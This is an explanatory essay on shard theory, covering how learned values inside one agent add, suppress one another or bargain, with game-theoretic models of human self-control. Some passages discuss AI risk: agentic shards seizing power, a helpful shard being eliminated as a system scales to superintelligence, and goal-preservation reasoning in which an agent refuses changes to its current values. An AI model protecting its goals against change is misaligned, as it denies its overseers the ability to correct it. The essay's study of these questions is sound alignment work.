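# Negotiation, competition and coalitions among values inside a single agent

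## What does it mean for the values of one agent to compete?

Shard theory is a research program about how learning from reward gives an agent its values. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, though its main examples come from human life. According to the theory, a trained agent has many learned values rather than a single overall goal. Each value is active only in certain situations, and the agent's behavior results from their combined and often conflicting influence. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who started the program, set out the idea in a 2022 post, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*.

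One example is a baby who likes juice and friendly adults. If a juice pouch lies on one side of the room and an adult sits on the other, the baby cannot crawl both ways at once, so some process in its brain has to turn two attractions into one movement. People commonly call that process a competition between values, but the phrase covers several different mechanisms, and telling them apart takes some vocabulary from machine learning.

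### From reward to action

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action an agent can take in its current state, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). The baby's state is what it sees and feels, and its actions include crawling to the pouch and crawling to the adult. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network is the policy.

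Reward is the signal that shapes the policy during training. It carries very little information. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes it as a single number that indicates whether the learner is doing the task correctly, but not what the right answer is. Sugar on the tongue triggers the signal in the baby, while a person can supply it to an artificial agent by giving positive rewards for desirable behavior and negative ones for undesirable behavior, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*.

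Because the reward is one number, it does not identify which of the many computations that ran beforehand should be strengthened. Selecting them is called credit assignment. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, offers a crude rule that a brain could plausibly follow: strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds and was not already running just before. This rule would strengthen the baby's recognition of the pouch and its reach toward it, along with any random twitches in the same half minute. Over many rewards the twitches drop out, because they do not reliably lead to juice. Credit assignment can also strengthen thoughts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's short summary of the post, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to it,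 such as the decision to spend time with the friend.

What training strengthens in a neural network may be a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out one identifiable computation. Language models contain some well-studied examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, mentions circuits that identify the indirect object of a sentence, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary".

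A network that chooses among actions usually ends by giving each option a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the pouch has a logit of 2 and the adult a logit of 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, for a total of 10.11. The baby crawls to the pouch with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73%, and to the adult with probability 27%. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, raising the pouch's logit alone makes the baby less likely to crawl to the adult.

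Economists and decision theorists instead describe choice with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers more. An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest sum. Suppose juice is worth 6 to the baby, play is worth 10 and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the baby has a 90% chance of opening the pouch and the adult has a 50% chance of staying long enough to play, the pouch has an expected utility of 5.4 and the adult 5.0, so the baby goes for the pouch. This description doesn't require the baby to have separate parts. Udell argues that a complete utility function is far too big for a brain to represent, and that in an agent with limited capacity it takes the form of a handful of shards, each standing for one term of the function.

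### Shards and subagents

A shard is a learned computation, strengthened by past reinforcement, that influences decisions when certain contexts trigger it. When the baby sees a pouch, its juice-shard activates and pushes toward drinking from the pouch. Shard theorists call this push a bid, and they use "planner" for the process that turns the bids of all active shards into one course of action. In the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 apply the term "shard" to both biological and artificial networks. They add that reinforcement makes a shard more likely to trigger again on similar inputs.

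The definition excludes some things that might look like values. An inborn reflex steers behavior, but reinforcement did not build it. A circuit that only detects the color red may be learned, but it does not steer behavior toward anything, and several shards may use it at once. The boundaries between shards are less clear. Udell describes how large shards grow out of small ones. If crying happens to bring a red lollipop within reach, and seeing it triggers an existing habit of grabbing, the next reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing, joining them in one chain. This chain can be counted as one shard or two, depending on the purpose.

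A subagent is a part of an agent that, unlike a simple shard, has its own goals and acts to further them. If someone hides the pouch in an unfamiliar cupboard, a simple juice-shard never triggers, because nothing in view resembles the situations that strengthened it. A juice subagent would search the cupboards, and might steer the baby away from any adult likely to interrupt the search. On Udell's account, the smallest shards are just circuits that produce a fixed behavior when they detect the right input, while large ones can become intelligent enough for game theory to describe them well. So the definition of a shard doesn't settle whether a given shard is also a subagent.

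*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) uses the word less strictly. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which the probable outcomes are the ones the agent favors. Its subagents are also distributions, and can stand for something as simple as the desires to eat, sleep and play. This condition is easier to meet, since a distribution can favor juice without doing anything to obtain it.

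### Four kinds of internal conflict

When the baby's juice-shard and adult-shard are both active, the conflict between them may be just addition. The juice-shard raises the pouch's logit by 2, the adult-shard raises the adult's by 1, and the baby crawls to the pouch 73% of the time. Neither shard's contribution depends on the other's. The juice-shard can also lower the score of any plan that leaves the pouch behind, which is still addition, with a negative number. Lee and colleagues point out that summing logits in a network that ends in a softmax amounts to what statisticians call logarithmic pooling.

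Under a winner-take-all arrangement, the shard with the strongest influence alone determines what the agent does. The juice-shard has the stronger influence, so the baby crawls to the pouch exactly as it would if the adult were not in the room. This differs from a policy that always picks the highest-scoring option, called greedy decoding in language models, because every shard may have contributed to that option's score.

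Suppression means that one shard lowers another's activation, influence or chance of being triggered. For example, the juice-shard might weaken the adult-shard's activation so that the baby hardly responds to the adult's smile. It might also suppress the adult-shard indirectly, by turning the baby's head toward the pouch until the adult is out of sight. Suppression differs from a negative bid, which lowers the score of an option rather than acting on another shard. A softmax can make it look as if one shard is suppressing another when none is, because raising one option's logit lowers the probability of the others.

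In bargaining, the parts agree on a joint course of action because each does better under it than at the disagreement point, which is what each part gets if there is no agreement. The baby drinks the juice first and then goes to the adult, instead of dithering between them and getting neither. Bargaining requires far more of the parts than the other processes do. Each part's behavior has to depend in some way on what would happen without a deal, and something has to ensure that the baby still goes to the adult once the juice is gone.

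One agent may show several of these forms of competition at once. Udell considers a person who swings between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A coalition of shards, meaning a set that act together and share control of behavior, suppresses the drinking shard by keeping the person away from anything connected with alcohol. When the person encounters a reminder of alcohol anyway, the drinking shard takes over, which looks more like winner-take-all. Udell presents the whole pattern as the result of shards negotiating badly.

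All four descriptions assume that the agent has parts distinct enough to conflict. Beren Millidge's *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) questions this assumption, asking what it would mean for shards to compete in a neural network. Millidge read shard theory as the empirical claim that training tends to build several loosely connected circuits, each for a behavior that was rewarded in the past. On this interpretation, a circuit is more active the more the current state resembles earlier rewarded states, and the active circuits then compete through a function such as the softmax. If the softmax is over actions, the circuits' influences add together. If it is over the circuits themselves, one circuit can take nearly all the control. Millidge was unsure how coalitions could arise, but suggested that the early stages of one circuit might also feed another, so that the two become active together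 and perhaps eventually merge.

The same essay describes networks that would have no competing shards. A network might first work out which action the situation calls for and then promote only that action, so any competition would be between interpretations of the situation. Or the network might be a single circuit, so tightly connected that each reward changes all of it and slightly shifts the probability of every option. Millidge did not settle which picture is right, and judged the evidence available in 2022 to be mixed.

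### Why the difference matters

The baby could also carry the pouch over to the adult. The juice-shard gives this option 1.5 and the adult-shard gives it 0.8. If the scores are added, the compromise totals 2.3, ahead of drinking on the spot at 2 and going to the adult without the pouch at 1, and the baby chooses it about half the time. Under winner-take-all, the juice-shard alone decides, so the baby drinks on the spot. If the juice-shard instead suppresses the adult-shard to a quarter of its strength, the compromise scores only 1.7 and falls below drinking on the spot. With bargaining, the result depends on the disagreement point, which is what each shard gets if they fail to agree and isn't included in these scores. If failing to agree becomes worse for the juice-shard than it used to be, the baby might go to the adult first, even though it likes juice as much as ever.

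Damage provides another way to tell the processes apart, and in artificial networks researchers can cause it deliberately by switching a component off. Suppose the baby has the two original options but loses the juice-shard. If the shards only added their influences, the pouch's logit drops to 0, the adult's stays at 1, and the baby goes to the adult 73% of the time. But the juice-shard may have been suppressing the adult-shard, reducing its strength from 3 to 1. The intact baby would have behaved in the same way, but removing the juice-shard would raise the adult's logit to 3 and the probability of going to the adult to 95%. If the adult-shard is removed instead, adding predicts that the probability of crawling to the pouch rises from 73% to 88%. Under winner-take-all nothing changes, because the adult-shard already had no effect. If the two shards had a bargain, the baby still drinks but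 no longer visits the adult afterward.

The processes also affect weak values differently. Where influences add, a weak value has a small effect in every situation that triggers it. Under winner-take-all, it has no effect whenever a stronger value is active. A suppressed value may only look weak, and can return at full strength in a situation where the value suppressing it is inactive. Bargaining can give a weak value a lasting share of control, but the size of that share depends on how much the stronger value would lose without a deal, and it may be very small.

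This last difference matters a lot for AI. Udell expects that training might give a system some human values mixed in with many alien ones, and hopes that the human values would bargain for what people care about as the system grew more capable. On this view, even a small share of control over the system's goals could preserve a great deal of value for humanity.

Two central questions for the theory are therefore whether the parts of a neural network can bargain or can only add their influences, and what would make a coalition of values stable. The remaining, empirical question is which of these processes researchers have found in agents built from separate value modules, in the circuits of language models, during training and in behavior.

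## How does shard theory say that shards bid, suppress one another and negotiate?

In Pope and Turner's account, bids are themselves learned. When the juice-shard activates, it does whatever has tended to produce plans that led to juice. Shard theorists build on this mechanism to explain self-control, the loss of old habits and even moral philosophy. These explanations require shards to do more and more, and people within the research program disagree about how much a shard can do.

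### Bids and the planner

The juice-shard can influence the planner without voting directly for an action. Lawrence Chan, writing as LawrenceC, makes this point in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, his December 2022 summary and critique of the program. The third thesis is that shards influence the planner by methods that reward has strengthened. Suppose the baby has often remembered drinking juice just before looking for juice and finding some. Reward then strengthens the juice-shard's tendency to bring up that memory. Drawing the planner's attention to a pouch in the room might work better, but if the shard has never done so, reward can't have strengthened that method, and the shard is no more likely to try it than any other random move. Such a shard repeats what has worked before, without planning or searching.

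In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that bids can affect which options come to mind as well as which option the agent picks. He declined to guess whether a single shard does both, since no evidence favors either answer. A thought can also trigger a shard. Pope gives the example of a shard that activates when a person is thinking rudely and pushes the next thoughts in a kinder direction, perhaps without visibly affecting behavior.

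The planner then has to turn conflicting bids into a plan that the agent can finish. If the baby is four crawls from the pouch and four from the adult, in opposite directions, and chooses between them afresh with even odds before every crawl, it will need 16 crawls on average to reach one of them. If it sticks to its first choice, it needs four. Keeping to one choice brings the reward sooner, and the reward strengthens whatever in the planning process kept the baby on course. On Pope and Turner's account, training gradually removes the dithering in this way, without the shards having to agree or stop bidding.

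Chan points out that shard theory does not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has, how the planner works or how the bids add up to an action. Shard theorists have suggested that the planner might be a separate process that proposes one step at a time and becomes less likely to propose steps that the shards bid against, or that it might be a group of shards that specialize in planning. Without these details, the bidding account cannot predict, for example, whether the baby will carry the pouch over to the adult, because that depends on how the bids are combined.

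### Keeping a rival inactive

According to the theory, some shards can respond to predictions as well as to the agent's immediate surroundings. Chan gives the example of a "be healthy" shard that steers a person away from a candy store. The candy-shard would bid strongly inside the store, but it is inactive while the person is choosing a route, so nothing opposes the detour. The detour suppresses the candy-shard indirectly, just as turning the baby's head could suppress the adult-shard.

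On AXRP, Pope used a similar case, hiding an Oreo from oneself, to argue that people do not have one fixed utility function. If eating the Oreo were always worth 3 to a person and staying fit were always worth 5, the person would leave the Oreo alone wherever it was, and hiding it would be pointless. But if seeing the Oreo triggers a shard that adds 4 to the score for eating it, the score rises to 7 and the person eats it. Keeping the Oreo in a cupboard holds the score at 3. The shards that are active beforehand, when the person is thinking about health in the abstract, can therefore prevail by controlling what the person sees later.

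Filan, who is vegan, questioned Pope's suggestion that choosing food and reflecting on philosophy activate different sets of shards, because Filan turns down meat on principle while looking at a menu. Pope replied that Filan was unusual, and that people may learn a preference for symmetry among their beliefs, which can extend a moral principle from humans to animals. This seems a fair explanation of where the principle came from. Filan's refusal also means that an abstract value can be active at the moment of temptation and outbid its rival. The theory does not yet explain when a value will outbid its rival and when it will have to rely on avoidance.

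Shard theorists have extended the idea to explain rationalization. In one example, an atheist named Alice is dating a religious man named Rick. Some of her shards have formed around pleasing Rick, and they favor plans in which she converts. Her other values would block a plan to convert for his sake, so she instead thinks that going to church would be respectful or interesting. She goes and finds the visits rewarding, a religion-shard forms, and she eventually converts.

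One problem with this story is that shards are supposed to draw on a shared model of the world. If the model predicts that churchgoing will lead to conversion, the prediction should also trigger Alice's atheist values, and they should bid against going to church, whatever the reason. The story works only if those values cannot respond to some of the planning. Alice's case may involve subconscious planning of this sort, but that is a large extra assumption.

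### How a shard fades

Avoidance has a lasting effect because reward can strengthen only computations that run. If the person never enters the candy store, the candy-shard never activates and gets no reinforcement, while the "be healthy" shard keeps getting some. Some versions of the theory add that even an active shard can weaken if other shards overrule it too often, because the agent then seldom carries out the plans that shard bids for and seldom gets the reward that would have followed.

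Chan's fifth thesis is that "Agentic shards will seize power." An agentic shard here has a specific goal and behaves strategically to achieve it in all contexts, which is close to the definition of a subagent. Such shards gain control over time because they keep triggering and prevent competing shards from triggering. Regularization, a family of training techniques that discourage needless complexity in a network, may speed up this process by removing circuits that no longer contribute.

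A footnote to the thesis offers a toy model in which each shard produces a single logit, and the softmax of those logits gives the probability that the agent follows each shard's advice. If an agentic shard and a simple one both have a logit of 2, each controls half of the agent's decisions. If reinforcement then raises the agentic shard's logit to 5 and leaves the other at 2, the agent follows the simple shard with probability e²/(e⁵ + e²), or just under 5%. If the agentic shard's logit reaches 8, that probability falls to about 0.25%.

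The model also shows how a shard's loss of influence could lead to further loss. If a shard is reinforced only when the agent takes the action it favors, a shard that controls 5% of decisions has about a tenth of the opportunities it had at 50%. However, the simple shard's own logit has not changed, so it would decide everything in a situation where the agentic shard was inactive. Something else, such as regularization or a bad experience, would have to weaken the shard itself. An old habit that returns at full force after years of avoidance fits the toy model better than the idea that shards weaken through disuse. Experiments on training would be needed to show whether circuits in real networks fade in either way.

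Shards face other threats besides strategic rivals. Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), which grew out of a brainstorming session with Udell, describes a shard for being helpful to humans that certain observations trigger. If the AI stops encountering those observations, the shard drops out without any contest. The shard may also lose influence because training limits its intelligence while shards with other goals keep getting smarter. Udell worried that scaling a well-behaved system up to superintelligence might lead a few shards to eliminate the rest.

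Chan agrees that the system as a whole should become more agentic as it becomes more coherent, but is ambivalent about whether this happens through something like a power grab or through shards merging and reconciling. A weak shard would lose its influence in a power grab but could keep some of it in a merger.

### Negotiation between large shards

Udell's *Shard Theory* gives the most ambitious account of how shards interact. Small shards affect each other only incidentally, because they share one body and are subject to the actions that other shards bring about. Large shards use a rich model of the world, and Udell treats them as players in a negotiation game, with interests that partly conflict and partly coincide. They can act only through their connections inside the network, the agent's behavior, and the process by which a brain trains itself to predict what it will observe.

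Udell describes a student with an offer from a top law school. The student dislikes their own egoistic streak and fears that the school and the lucrative jobs that follow would make it worse. The money would serve many of the student's other goals, yet they turn the offer down. On Udell's reading, success there would repeatedly reward the egoistic shard. The other shards can foresee this, and use their combined control to refuse the offer "while they still have a veto".

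Heroin works the same way, only faster. The drug activates the brain's reward circuitry very strongly, but most people who know this don't take it. According to Udell, this is because they can predict that one dose would build a powerful drug-shard and that the resulting life would serve none of their present values. Udell's binge drinker, by contrast, is an example of poor negotiation.

Udell expects shards that negotiate well to look for one policy that the agent can follow no matter which of them is active. Suppose an honesty-shard activates in conversations with friends and a kindness-shard activates around people who are ill. The rule "tell the truth unless it would do serious harm" might satisfy both. The rule also has implications for spies and poker players, but neither shard is active in those contexts, so the negotiation does not settle whether those implications are acceptable.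 Udell thinks moral philosophy resembles this search. Philosophers test a theory against intuitions about particular cases, and so far they have not found one that agrees with all of those intuitions.

On the same account, shards that negotiated perfectly would jointly behave much like an agent maximizing a single utility function that blends their interests. Pope once believed something similar, but told AXRP that it now seemed to require far too much computation. The shards would have to make every trade that benefits them, including the equivalent of insurance against situations in which they are inactive. To weight each shard correctly, the agent would need to predict which contexts it will meet and which shards each context will trigger. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are about a million possible contexts, and with 40 features there are more than a trillion. A mistaken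 forecast would give some shards too much weight and others too little. Pope still compares human values to "negotiated coalitions", but these coalitions would miss many beneficial trades.

### How much strategy can a shard have?

Pope and Turner are more cautious than Udell about how much agency shards have. In their 2022 post, they say that shards range from simple if-then rules to circuits that can plan, but they deny that shards are full subagents with their own models of the world. They estimate that most shards optimize only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does. A thermostat turns on the heat when the room gets cold, but it doesn't predict that someone is about to change the setting or act to stop them.

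The two positions are technically compatible, since most shards could work like thermostats while a few large ones negotiate. But the account of negotiation depends entirely on those few, and the theory does little to explain how a circuit that grabs lollipops develops into one that can anticipate a rival's growth. Chan's summary has the same gap, since it describes shards as executing learned strategies without planning by default, but also describes the ones that plan as ending up in control.

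Reinforcement alone may produce behavior that looks strategic, without any planning. A commenter on Chan's article, who had earlier written a series of posts about subagents that compete through bids, describes how a person might learn to block their own anger. Anger often leads to harm, so reward strengthens any mental habit that interrupts it, for example by producing a feeling of confusion. Eventually the person seems to contain a confused subagent whose purpose is to keep the angry one quiet, though no part of the person planned this. Reinforcement could likewise teach someone to walk past the candy store, if walking past had often turned out well.

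Kwa doubts that competition and negotiation fully explain values, even where reflection is involved. In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, Kwa traces a personal concern for animal suffering to several sources: the concern had high status in Kwa's culture, abstract reasoning linked animal suffering to human suffering, and a month of veganism, undertaken for moral clarity, seemed to improve Kwa's intuitions. Describing this as a contest between a shard that objects to animal suffering and another that tolerates it would leave out most of these influences.

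### Would a single agent behave the same way?

A commenter on Udell's *Shard Theory* objected more directly that an agent with one utility function and no competing parts would also refuse in the law-school and heroin cases. Suppose the agent's present values rate its expected future at 10. Heroin would add 3 in pleasure but replace those values with a craving for heroin, and the agent would then pursue a future that its present values rate at only 2. Taking the drug scores 5, so the agent declines. Protecting its current goals is useful for nearly any goal the agent might have, and the same calculation applies to the law-school case.

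The commenter also suggested ways such an agent could develop without negotiation between shards. One shard might contain part of a world model, left over from learning to crawl around a room, and another a search procedure, left over from learning to find the right word. Neither can think strategically alone, but together they can plan, and reward could strengthen the habit of activating them together. The resulting planner would pursue a mixture of the many things its component shards favored. Alternatively, the brain might grow smoothly into a planner without having separate shards, or training might directly reinforce a general tendency toward coherence.

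A short post by peligrietzer gives an even simpler example. Someone tries taking ketamine before studying math, and the experience directly reinforces the habit. It also teaches the person about the habit's implications, which an established shard for studying math opposes. The overall result is a disposition against taking ketamine before studying. The math-shard bids against this plan as it would against any plan whose predicted results it disfavors. It does not have to reason about its own survival or about how a ketamine-shard might grow.

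Udell argued for internal games on the grounds that the alternatives could not explain these cases. If people simply pursued reward, they ought to want heroin, and if their utility function were fixed, the fear of becoming an egoist would make no sense. The first point stands, and the commenter grants it. The second fails once the agent knows that experience can change its values, because it can judge a future change by the values it has now. The two cases are therefore evidence that people care about things other than reward and try to keep caring about them, but not that this caring is divided among internal players.

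The hidden Oreo and the binge drinker are harder to explain with a single consistent utility function. Hiding the Oreo makes sense only if seeing it would change the person's choice, and the drinker's priorities seem to reverse whenever a reminder of alcohol appears. Something in these people must respond to context in ways that their planning doesn't control. But one planner and one stubborn habit would be enough to explain this, without any negotiation between them. Sleepwalkers who lock the front door before bed manage their own behavior in the same way, and this doesn't involve negotiation either.

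To bargain, the drinking shard would also have to foresee what a deal would bring and accept it. A drinker might allow himself two beers every Saturday because a total ban has always ended in a binge. This looks like a deal made under the threat of a binge, but a planner that had noticed the pattern could adopt the same rule without the shard foreseeing or accepting anything. Udell's examples are therefore much better evidence of suppression than of negotiation.

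## How can a conflict between values be modeled as a game?

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of moves. A situation is a game when each player's best move depends on what the others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's path depends only on force, weight and slope, but the person may see the kick coming and dodge. The usual solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player would gain by changing only its own move.

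A shard that keeps a rival inactive may be dealing with something like a rock, if the rival only reacts to what is in front of it, or something like a person, if the rival anticipates interference. Researchers have modeled self-control as a contest for control, as a leader managing a follower, and as a bargain among a person's successive selves, and these games require very different things of their players.

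### A contest for control

Suppose two drives favor different actions, and each spends some effort, e1 or e2, to win control of behavior. The first drive wins with probability e1/(e1 + e2). Winning is worth V to either drive, and both pay for their effort whether they win or lose. The first drive's expected payoff is therefore

V × e1/(e1 + e2) − e1.

The first drive's expected prize rises with its effort at the rate V × e2/(e1 + e2)². Each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the drive's payoff, so it should add effort until this rate falls to 1. The same reasoning for the second drive gives V × e1/(e1 + e2)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if the efforts are equal. Setting both efforts to e gives V/(4e) = 1, so each drive's effort is V/4.

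If the prize is worth 8, each drive spends 2, wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 4 − 2 = 2. If one drive spent only 1 while the other still spent 2, its chance of winning would fall to a third and its expected payoff to about 1.7. Spending 3 would leave it with 1.8. Together the drives use up 4, half the value of the prize, for the same odds as a coin toss, which would give each an expected payoff of 4. But a promise to toss a coin instead would not hold, because if one drive spent nothing, the other could win with the slightest effort. The drives therefore have something to bargain over, with a payoff of 2 each as the disagreement point.

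Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, solve a version with unequal stakes. A far-sighted self and a short-sighted self compete by spending resources such as nervous energy, much as interest groups spend money to lobby a government. In equilibrium, each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total stakes. If the far-sighted self gains 6 when the person eats salad rather than cake, and the short-sighted self gains 2 when the person eats cake rather than salad, the person eats the cake 25% of the time. A cue such as the smell of baking can make each unit of the short-sighted self's effort count for more without changing the stakes. If each unit counts triple, the odds of eating the cake also triple, so the person eats it 50% of the time.

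Bénabou and Pycia designed this contest to match a single-agent theory by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In that theory, the agent always chooses the option it ranks highest overall, but resisting temptation is psychologically taxing. Suppose the salad is worth 8 in the long run and the cake nothing, while the cake has a temptation value of 2 and the salad none. The single agent eats the salad and values a menu with both dishes at 8 − 2 = 6. In the contest, the stakes are again 6 and 2, so the person eats the salad 75% of the time, and 75% of 8 is also 6. Both theories therefore imply the same willingness to pay for a menu without cake. They differ only in what they predict the person will eat when both dishes are available, because the divided agent eats the cake 25% of the time.

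The players in this contest don't need memory or foresight, but each must adjust its effort to the other's and bear the burden of that effort itself. Bénabou and Pycia reinterpret a theory and offer no data showing that anything in the brain behaves this way. The wasted effort is also puzzling, because evolution selects whole animals, and an animal that settled its conflicts with less effort should do better. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) partly answer this objection in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, where they conclude that conflict can emerge inside a collective even when natural selection acts only on the whole. Their conclusion supports the possibility of internal conflict, but it is not evidence for this particular contest.

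### A leader and a follower

A far-sighted self can avoid much of the conflict by moving first. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1977) divides a person into a planner, who cares about the whole of life, and a series of doers, one for each moment, who care only about the present. Unlike the planner in shard theory, this one has preferences of its own. It can influence the doers through rewards, punishments and rules, but this takes effort. The paper applies the model to saving and spending. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed the model among Richard Thaler's main contributions when it awarded him the Nobel prize in economics.

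*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) develops a more general version. In each period, the far-sighted self moves first and can change how attractive each option is to the short-sighted self, which then acts. Both selves have the same preferences about the present, but only the far-sighted self cares about the future. Changing the short-sighted self's preferences lowers the person's utility by an amount that depends on how much immediate pleasure the person gives up.

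For example, a shopper can reach the checkout through the sweets aisle or another aisle of the same length. Sweets bring 4 in immediate pleasure and 6 in later harm, and the effort of self-control subtracts 0.75 for each unit of pleasure forgone. Solving the game starts with the last move. In the sweets aisle, the short-sighted self will buy unless the far-sighted self intervenes. For the far-sighted self, buying is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and preventing it is worth −0.75 × 4 = −3, so it lets the purchase happen. It would resist only if self-control subtracted less than 0.5 per unit.

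At the entrance, the sweets are still in the future, so the short-sighted self doesn't care which aisle the shopper takes. The far-sighted self can choose the other aisle with almost no effort and end up with 0 instead of −2. Even if the other aisle were longer and the extra walk meant an immediate loss of 0.5, overcoming the short-sighted self's reluctance would add a loss of only 0.375. The total loss of 0.875 would still be smaller than the loss of 2 from going past the sweets.

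Hiding the Oreo follows this logic, and generals have used it too. The *Game Theory* entry describes how Cortez burned his ships after landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. Fudenberg and Levine mention smokers who buy single packs although cartons are much cheaper, apparently to keep fewer cigarettes in the house. They point out that a law limiting cigarette sales to the first day of each month could backfire by leading these smokers to stock up and then smoke more.

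Only the leader in this game needs foresight. The follower makes every outward move, but it takes whatever is most attractive at the time and needs no memory or expectations to do so, which makes it much more like a rock than a person. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under their assumptions, the game has the same solutions as a problem in which one agent maximizes a single objective that includes the cost of self-control.

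Such an agent can still behave in ways that a fixed ranking of options would not allow. Suppose broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream have overall values of 10, 7 and 1 and give immediate pleasures of 0, 1 and 3. Self-control lowers each option's score by the square of the immediate pleasure forgone. With only broccoli and yogurt available, broccoli scores 10 − 1 = 9 and yogurt 7, so the person eats broccoli. Adding ice cream lowers broccoli to 10 − 9 = 1 and yogurt to 7 − 4 = 3, while ice cream scores 1. The person now eats yogurt, because the ice cream has made broccoli too hard to choose.

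The best-known evidence for a cost of this kind, which Fudenberg and Levine cite, is a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin. People memorized a two-digit or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on their way to another room. When the real desserts were in front of them, 63% of those with seven digits to remember chose the cake, compared with 41% of those with two. When they saw only photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%, not a statistically significant difference. Fudenberg and Levine argue that memorizing uses up mental resources that the far-sighted self needs for self-control. The contrast with the photographs shows that vividness also matters, which would fit the cue in Bénabou and Pycia's contest.

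Choosing cake may not be a failure of self-control, though. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers do not consider it a self-control failure to pick an enjoyable food over a healthy one. They use the term only for choices that violate a long-term goal and that they expect to regret. The cake experiment is therefore stronger evidence that mental load shifts choices toward tempting food than that a far-sighted self has lost a struggle.

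In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show that the predictions of their own earlier model depend too much on exactly when decisions happen. If the shopper has to wait one short period between picking up the sweets and eating them, a self that cares only about the current period has no reason to pick them up, and the temptation disappears. Letting the short-sighted self look slightly ahead fixes this problem but makes the model a little more complicated.

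### A bargain among successive selves

People sometimes resist an immediate temptation without having arranged anything in advance. George Ainslie (2012) argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that rival models can explain this only by adding a separate source of motivation or by removing the temptation from consideration beforehand. His own explanation, which Udell cites in support of negotiation among shards, relies on how a reward's value changes with delay.

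In hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D has a present value of A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have 50 now or 100 after 1.5 days. The 100 is worth 100/2.5 = 40 now, so the person takes the 50. Five days earlier, the same person would have preferred the 100, since the 50 was then worth 50/6 = 8.3 and the 100 was worth 100/7.5 = 13.3. The preference reverses half a day before the smaller reward becomes available.

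Now suppose the same choice comes up every five days, and the person decides on four of them at once:

| Choice made on | Present value of taking 50 | Present value of waiting for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Day 5 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Day 10 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Day 15 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| All four | 66.0 | 67.0 |

Waiting loses 10 in value today but gains about 11 over the three later choices, so the bundle narrowly favors waiting. A bundle of only three choices would still favor the smaller rewards. The effect depends on the hyperbolic shape of the curve. Under exponential discounting, where each day of delay removes the same percentage of value, waiting would be worth 40/50 of the smaller reward in every row and in the total. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022), a study of cigarette smokers, describes the bundling effect as a prediction unique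 to hyperbolic discounting.

In Ainslie's game, the players are the person's successive selves, on day 0, day 5 and so on. Each decides only whether to take or wait on its own day, and none can bind the next. Today's self would most like to take the 50 now and have all the later selves wait, but it holds back because it expects them to do as it does. If a lapse today convinces the person that the later selves will lapse too, the person loses the expected benefits of the whole series instead of just one larger reward, and the comparison becomes 66 against 67. A person who breaks a diet once and concludes that the diet is over has made this inference.

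The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the prospect of future betrayal can keep them cooperating. Each self likewise gains 10 on its own day by taking the smaller reward, but values a series in which every self waits above one in which every self takes. Unlike repeated players, later selves cannot punish an earlier one, which no longer exists, so the deterrent is the current self's own forecast of rewards it already cares about.

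That forecast has to depend very strongly on today's choice. In the four-choice example, waiting today is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of waiting on each later occasion by about 91 percentage points. With ten choices, about 51 points is enough. If the series has a known end, the last self has no later choices to influence and will take the 50. The self before it can foresee this and has no reason to wait either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier self, back to day 0. A personal rule therefore works best when the selves can't foresee a last occasion. They must also remember what earlier selves did and treat it as evidence about what later ones will do.

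Bundling has increased tolerance for delay in experiments with rats and people. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) looked for the immediate reward that rats valued as much as a standard delayed one. The rats tolerated delay better when each press delivered the chosen reward three times in a row instead of once. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) gave 252 American adults hypothetical choices between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later. Each total was paid all at once or in three or nine installments, so larger bundles did not mean more money. The typical wait that people would accept for the first larger payment was 266 days with one payment, 443 with three and 715 with nine. Adding up the hyperbolically discounted values of the payments predicted the averages fairly well, but individuals varied widely.

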